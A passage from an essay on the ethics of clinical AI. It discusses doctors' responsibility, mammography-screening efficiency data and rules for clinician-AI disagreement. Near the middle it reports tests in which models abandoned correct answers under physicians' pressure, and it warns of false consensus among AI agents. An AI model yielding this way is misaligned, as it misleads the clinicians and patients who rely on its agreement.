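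Each of the six competencies gives the doctor something more to know or do, which seems to invite this objection, but these forward-looking duties do not make her responsible for guaranteeing the system's safety. Sand and colleagues say that trainees who lack the competencies should not use AI unsupervised. A hospital that took this seriously would have to train its doctors before introducing a system, or postpone introducing it. Someone at the bedside also has to know what the thyroid tool can and cannot do, no matter how much the developer has done to make it safe.

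This reply works only if hospitals give doctors the means to carry out their duties. According to Duke Health's *Comment*, which summarises work by Davy van de Sande and two co-authors, a doctor needs knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical way to intervene. The six competencies mainly concern knowledge. If an endocrinologist has five minutes for each patient, better training will not give her time to investigate a warning, and it would be unfair to blame her for an error she had no realistic chance of catching. In *Meaningful Responsibilisation*, Wiliński and Ranisch accept that doctors may take on responsibility for harm caused by AI because of their expertise and professional role, but they too see a danger that medical staff will become scapegoats.

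As AI advances, doctors who correct its output may make the result worse on some tasks. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) describes studies in which AI alone did better on complex medical reasoning tasks than doctors who could use the same AI. According to the article, these tasks cover only part of clinical practice, and someone would still have to check the input data and monitor performance. But if the finding holds in real care, a duty to review every output will be hard to defend, and doctors' time would be better spent on cases where their review helps.

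### What the work costs

Supporters of medical AI often promise that it will save time, but all these duties take time. Jongsma and colleagues (2024) argue that an accurate system is not necessarily efficient, meaning that it achieves the same or better results with fewer resources. Specialists have to label images to keep systems accurate, and doctors need training both to work with AI and to manage without it. Any savings may also disappear if hospitals start using an accurate system for more patients and more purposes. Email is quicker to send than a letter, but people now spend more time on email than they ever spent on letters.

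Jongsma and colleagues criticise the 2023 interim report of the Swedish mammography trial mentioned earlier, among other papers, for treating accuracy as sufficient for efficiency. The criticism is only partly fair. According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), the researchers measured a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload rather than simply inferring a saving from the system's accuracy.

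The trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, the system sent low-risk examinations to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the workload for the whole trial in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) added two years of follow-up in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a negative screening, before the next one is due or within two years.

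| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for further tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the result met the researchers' requirement that the rate be no more than 20% higher. Radiologists did far fewer readings with AI, and there was no sign that they missed more cancers.

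The hospitals saved readings by sending most examinations to one radiologist instead of two, which the system's accuracy made safe. If two radiologists had still read every mammogram, the same system would have saved no readings. Jongsma and colleagues are therefore right that accuracy alone does not produce efficiency, although the trial is evidence that an accurate system can improve it.

The 44% reduction is in the number of readings, although DocWire News' *AI Screening Accuracy in MASAI Trial Reduced Screen-Reading Time for Mammography* presented it as a saving of time. Radiologists may spend longer on an image when AI has marked suspicious areas, but each reading would have to take about 80% longer on average to cancel out the saving. The AI group also had 65 more meetings to agree on difficult cases and 83 more recalls, but these are small numbers compared with the 48,444 fewer readings.

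The extra cancers matter more for the workload outside the reading room. Radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening with AI, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Doctors would probably have found some of the others later, when they might have been harder to treat. Others may never have caused symptoms, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily. Two years of follow-up is not enough to tell these cases apart, and the figure for reading workload does not include the work of treatment.

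It also does not include buying and maintaining the system, training staff or monitoring performance. Kristina Lång, the trial's lead author, told ecancer that hospitals should monitor such systems continuously and that studies of cost-effectiveness were still needed. The trial is strong evidence that AI can make reading mammograms more efficient, but it is not yet clear whether AI makes screening as a whole cheaper.

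The benefit could also shrink over time if radiologists lose skill. Those in the trial were moderately to highly experienced. If a screening programme keeps the same number of radiologists, each will read little more than half as many mammograms as before, and new radiologists will have fewer to learn from. Hospitals could have them practise on old mammograms whose outcomes are known, but that would take up some of the time saved.

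## What to do when doctor and AI disagree

A radiologist who has all six competencies will still sometimes read a scan differently from the program she uses. Ethicists call this a clinician-AI disagreement, meaning that the system's output differs from the course of action the clinician prefers. The term does not imply that the system holds an opinion.

### The rule of disagreement

In *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* (2021), Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel, ethicists at RWTH Aachen University, proposed a rule for cases where doctor and AI disagree. They start from the second opinions that doctors already give one another. Two doctors who disagree can exchange reasons until one persuades the other or they see that they need more evidence. They also share responsibility for the diagnosis.

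Kempt and Nagel think AI can do neither. In their view, methods such as LIME do not solve this, because the doctor has to interpret the results and brings her own assumptions to them. She can neither refute the AI's output nor justify ignoring it. They compare her to a doctor whose colleague gives a dissenting diagnosis and dies before explaining it. That doctor could not simply adopt the diagnosis, however good her colleague's record, because he can no longer take responsibility for it.

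Under Kempt and Nagel's rule, a doctor must ask another doctor if the AI contradicts her diagnosis. If the AI confirms it, she may go ahead, and the hospital saves the time a colleague would have spent on a second opinion. They accept that this gives up some of AI's advantages. The doctor still has to make the first diagnosis herself, so the rule does little to relieve a shortage of doctors.

The doctor might also look at the AI's output first and fit her diagnosis to it. In a blog post, *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), Kempt and Nagel suggest that a system that only reacts to the doctor's diagnosis could prevent this. The German mammography program worked similarly, showing alerts only after the radiologist had judged the images normal.

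### Whether agreement needs checking too

*Agree to disagree* (Jongsma and Sand, 2022) argues that doctors owe a justification when opinions agree as well as when they differ. Two doctors can reach the same diagnosis for different reasons or by coincidence, and both can be wrong. They can discover this by comparing reasons, which a doctor cannot do with an opaque system. Jongsma and Sand conclude that a rule requiring another doctor when doctor and AI disagree would have to require one when they agree as well. AI would then make diagnosis slower instead of faster, which they consider a strong reason to reject the rule. They would rather make systems easier to understand and prepare doctors through forward-looking responsibility.

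A false confirmation, a term Pozzi and colleagues take from Rosenbacke and co-authors, occurs when clinician and AI agree but are both wrong. The agreement can make the doctor surer of her mistake. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a study of how clinicians use different kinds of AI information, one participant who had decided against giving a patient fluids got "a little reassurance" from learning that most clinicians had done the same. Cardiologists interviewed for *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease* also said they would rely on the system if it confirmed their view.

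However, greater confidence is often reasonable. Suppose a doctor and an AI system each answer a yes-or-no question about 100 patients, and each is wrong about ten. These invented figures show what happens if their mistakes are unrelated, and what happens if half of their mistakes are about the same patients.

| | Unrelated mistakes | Half of mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81 | 85 |
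| Only the doctor wrong | 9 | 5 |
| Only the AI wrong | 9 | 5 |
| Both wrong | 1 | 5 |

When the doctor and the AI agree, they are wrong about one patient in 82 in the first case and one in 18 in the second. When they disagree, the doctor is wrong half the time in both cases. A colleague's opinion is therefore far more useful after a disagreement, and the rule would require one for only 18 patients out of 100 in the first case and 10 in the second. Jongsma and Sand are right that agreement needs a justification, but that doesn't mean another doctor has to provide it.

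In the second column, half of the doctor's mistakes go unnoticed, which also supports their worry. To learn how often this happens, a hospital would have to recheck a sample of cases where the doctor and the AI agreed. Shared mistakes are likely when a system has learned from images that doctors labelled, since it may have learned their errors too.

A chatbot may also agree because the doctor has told it what she thinks. Kempt and Nagel assumed that a doctor's arguments would not persuade a machine. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) describes tests in which models first answered a case correctly. A physician, three physicians or a hospital committee then told the model that it was wrong, and in some tests the physician supported a wrong answer with a plausible but invented argument. As the title indicates, models can be persuaded to abandon a correct answer.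 If a chatbot changes its answer after a doctor objects, its agreement is poor evidence that she is right.

Asking several AI agents may not help either. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) recommends counting a later agent's agreement as assurance only if that agent re-examines the source material and adds something, such as new evidence or a challenge to an unsupported claim.

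### An elderly patient with a small lung clot

Pozzi and colleagues extend Kempt and Nagel's rule from diagnosis to treatment, where a doctor must also weigh risks and the patient's wishes. In their hypothetical case, a 75-year-old arrives at an emergency department with sudden breathlessness, mild chest pain and a racing heart. The patient has chronic kidney disease and a history of bleeding in the gut. A CT scan shows a small clot in a minor artery of the lung.

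Untreated clots in the lung can kill as many as 30% of patients, but clots this small may not always need treatment. Anticoagulants, drugs that stop clots growing, can cause serious bleeding. Guidelines leave the doctor to decide whether to prescribe them.

In this imagined case, the hospital has used a system called PE-TER for more than five years, and its recommendations are about as good as clinicians'. PE-TER recommends a full dose of anticoagulants, but Dr Parker, an experienced clinician, would give no drugs and monitor the patient closely. The patient is stable and worries about anticoagulants after earlier bad experiences.

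#### Deferring to the system

If an AI system makes better decisions than doctors, a doctor who follows it will serve her patients better on average and decide faster. Bjerring and Busch, two philosophers whom Pozzi and colleagues discuss, argue that a doctor who cares only about getting the answer right should defer to a superior system. But they warn that this could undermine patient-centred medicine.

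Pozzi and colleagues object that PE-TER and Dr Parker draw on different information. The system can compare the patient with many similar ones, but Dr Parker has seen how the patient is doing and heard about the earlier experiences. They also value the tacit knowledge that doctors gain over years of practice, and they think good performance alone does not make a system an expert.

Doctors can also defer to a system that is wrong. In *When you work with intelligent machines*, Bihorac (2026) describes a trial in Pakistan by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, in which 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases. Physicians given accurate AI suggestions averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given deliberate errors in three of the suggestions averaged 73.3%. In one case, the AI supported a wrong diagnosis by citing a muscle test whose results nobody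 had given the physicians. A doctor could catch that error by asking where the test results were, without understanding the algorithm.

The argument for deference is stronger in diagnosis than in the case Pozzi and colleagues chose. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarises an article by two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, who accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis. But they want doctors to remain accountable for treatment, which involves weighing a patient's circumstances and accepting risk.

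#### Overruling the system

Many guidelines require that a human be able to overrule medical AI. A doctor can then stop the system's errors quickly, it is clear who is responsible, and patients may find AI more acceptable. Pozzi and colleagues complain that such rules do not specify when overruling is appropriate. A doctor who dislikes algorithms might reject good advice, and the hospital would lose the benefit of the system.

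They cite a 2015 rollercoaster crash at Alton Towers, a British theme park, as an example of harmful overruling. Staff overrode a computerised safety system, and five people suffered serious injuries. They acknowledge that researchers have barely studied such harm in medicine, so the example shows only that wrongly overruling a computer can be dangerous.

One of the rules they criticise is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly and stop the system. Under paragraph 4(d), which Pozzi and colleagues quote, they must also be able to decide not to use it, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output.

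AI medical devices generally count as high-risk if EU device law requires an independent body to assess them. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk AI, as the *National Law Review* reported that month in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, those duties now apply from 2 August 2028.

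Article 14 regulates the design and oversight of AI systems, not the choice of treatment, so it gives Dr Parker no advice about anticoagulants. Having the power to overrule the system does not oblige her to use that power or to ignore what she has learned from the output. Pozzi and colleagues concede that the overruling approach does not require doctors to overrule every time. They suggest that it leaves no room for a compromise, but paragraph 4(d) does not rule one out.

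Doctors may also hesitate to use this power for fear of being sued. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes simulated trials by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues. When a radiologist had missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged, mock jurors sided with the plaintiff 72.9% of the time. In a case about a missed lung cancer, the figure was 78.7%. Both figures were higher than when the AI had agreed with the radiologist, but fewer jurors ruled against the doctor if they learned the system's error rate. The radiologist was wrong in these scenarios, so they do not show how jurors would treat a doctor who followed bad advice from an AI. Bernstein worries that doctors will order unnecessary scans to protect themselves.

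*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) found that radiologists also came to disagree less with a real program that looks for lung clots. Disagreement fell sharply in the first two years after the program's introduction and then levelled off. It fell in cases where the program had detected a clot. When the program had not detected one, radiologists found one in a steady 2–3% of cases. The rates alone cannot show whether radiologists learned when the program was right or became too willing to accept its findings.

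#### Asking another doctor

A second doctor brings more expertise, and the two can discuss their reasons and explain the decision to the patient. Pozzi and colleagues object that waiting for one could delay urgent treatment. The second doctor also has biases, and might recommend a third option, such as drugs that dissolve clots.

Dr Parker's patient is stable and she does not plan to give any drugs, so the delay from a short call to a colleague is a weak objection. A stronger one is that the colleague may be no better able than she is to judge which risk this patient should take.

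### The assumptions behind all three approaches

Pozzi and colleagues reject four assumptions they find behind these approaches: that doctors should always resolve a disagreement, that epistemic authority should settle it, that agreement is unproblematic, and that doctor and AI are opponents.

The philosopher Arnon Keren defines an epistemic authority as a source whose word people take as a reason to stop weighing other evidence. Pozzi and colleagues use this definition and think neither PE-TER nor Dr Parker should have that status, because each has information the other lacks. But the definition is demanding, and a doctor can give a system's output great weight without ignoring everything else. Two doctors discussing a patient don't need such an authority either, so the criticism fits Kempt and Nagel poorly.

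Pozzi and colleagues also argue that a disagreement can be useful even if nobody resolves it, because it can reveal uncertainty and make a doctor more careful. This is true of beliefs, but doctors still have to act. In *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi and Jongsma describe a 68-year-old whose doctor suspects a stomach or bowel problem and suggests outpatient follow-up, while the AI flags a probable cardiac event and advises immediate admission. Even if the doctor remains unsure which is correct, she must decide whether to send the patient home. Pozzi and Jongsma leave open how to tell which disagreements need resolving.

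### Why they disagree, and the middle course

The right response depends on what causes the disagreement, and Pozzi and colleagues distinguish three sources. Dr Parker's and PE-TER's recommendations may be based on different evidence, for example if only she knows how the patient looks and feels. They may be based on the same evidence, weighed differently, since there is no objective standard for how much risk of bleeding is acceptable. Or they may reflect different values. As in the 2021 example of the premature babies, caution can support either recommendation, because PE-TER's guards against the clot and Dr Parker's against bleeding.

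The article is inconsistent about which of these applies. At first, PE-TER can adjust its advice for patients at high risk of bleeding. Later, it compares the patient with others who are stable and "otherwise healthy", despite the kidney disease and the earlier bleeding, and then it may rely mainly on the CT scan. Dr Parker has a good reason to discount PE-TER's advice if it did not take the bleeding into account, but she has to take the advice more seriously if it did.

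Pozzi and colleagues suggest that Dr Parker might choose a short course of anticoagulants, which carries a lower risk of bleeding than the full dose. Although she would not be following PE-TER, its output would still affect her decision, since she would otherwise have given no drugs. They also mention other responses, such as gathering more evidence, repeating a test or referring the patient to a specialist.

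But a compromise between two treatments can still be wrong. If the clot is harmless, even a short course exposes the patient to a needless risk of bleeding, and if it is dangerous, a short course may not be enough. Dr Parker therefore needs a reason to prefer the short course to her first plan. PE-TER's record could provide one if it shows that the system is reliable, because its recommendation would then be some evidence that she has underestimated the clot.

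Pozzi and colleagues hold that Dr Parker must tell the patient about the clot even if she decides not to treat it. Pozzi and Jongsma ask whether patients should also hear about the disagreement. According to epocrates' *ACP issues ethics guidance for AI at point of care* (2026), the American College of Physicians wants doctors to disclose AI use when it affects a patient's care. In this case the patient should also hear about the disagreement, because the choice depends partly on whether they fear a clot more than a bleed.

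### Whether doctors can do without a protocol

Pozzi and colleagues criticise oversight rules for leaving doctors to work out when to overrule AI, but their own advice is just as vague. They reject a standard protocol for all disagreements and ask doctors to take the AI's information into account "depending on context".

A protocol could, however, set out what a doctor should ask without dictating the answer. *When clinical AI and learner reasoning conflict* (2026) proposes one for people training in the health professions, with four stages: Surface, Explore, Evaluate and Decide. A more specific protocol could be based on Pozzi and colleagues' three sources of disagreement. Under that protocol, Dr Parker would first check whether PE-TER had the full history. If it did, she could ask a colleague whether she was giving too little weight to the clot. If the choice still depended on which risk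 was worse, she would discuss it with the patient.

Narrower protocols can also work well for decisions that doctors make thousands of times. The Swedish mammography trial saved many readings by using a fixed rule to determine which examinations a second radiologist read. Pozzi and colleagues object only to a single protocol for every type of disagreement, so they could accept both kinds.

### Reasons or a track record

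There is a deeper tension between this work and Jongsma's 2021 paper with Durán, which held that a system's reliability can justify belief in its output without an explanation. A year later, Jongsma and Sand argued that every case of agreement needs its own justification, in the form of a reason for reaching the same conclusion. An opaque system cannot give such a reason. Taken strictly, their argument would mean a doctor could never treat the output of a reliable but opaque system as confirmation. Kempt and Nagel likewise consider a system's track record a general argument that does not apply to a particular disagreement.

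Hospitals could help by measuring how often a system is right when an experienced doctor disagrees with it. A system that is right 90% of the time overall may be right much less often in those cases. Only a small minority of the German mammography alerts led to the discovery of a cancer. A radiologist who knows this should expect most alerts to be false alarms, but she still has good reason to look again, because a few point to cancers she has missed.

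Such records are harder to compile for treatment. If Dr Parker gives no drugs and the patient recovers, nobody learns what a full dose would have done. Researchers would have to compare the outcomes of many similar patients, preferably in a randomised trial.

Systems could also show doctors when to be careful. In *Computer Says*, an editorial from August 2026, Starke, Drogt and Jongsma want developers to design AI that encourages epistemic humility, a readiness to acknowledge the limits of one's knowledge. It would display its uncertainty, point out missing data and mark decisions that also depend on the patient's own experience. PE-TER could then warn Dr Parker that it had no information about the patient's worries. The warning would help her judge whether the algorithm's usual reliability applied to this patient, though it would not explain the algorithm. Starke and colleagues add that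 a system can also mislead by being too cautious when the evidence is clear.

They also want AI to preserve "the normative priority of human judgment", which seems to conflict with Pozzi and colleagues' refusal to treat doctors as epistemic authorities. The two views are compatible if the priority is about who decides. Dr Parker should make the decision with her patient because she has to answer for it, but that does not make her estimate of the clot's danger more accurate than PE-TER's.
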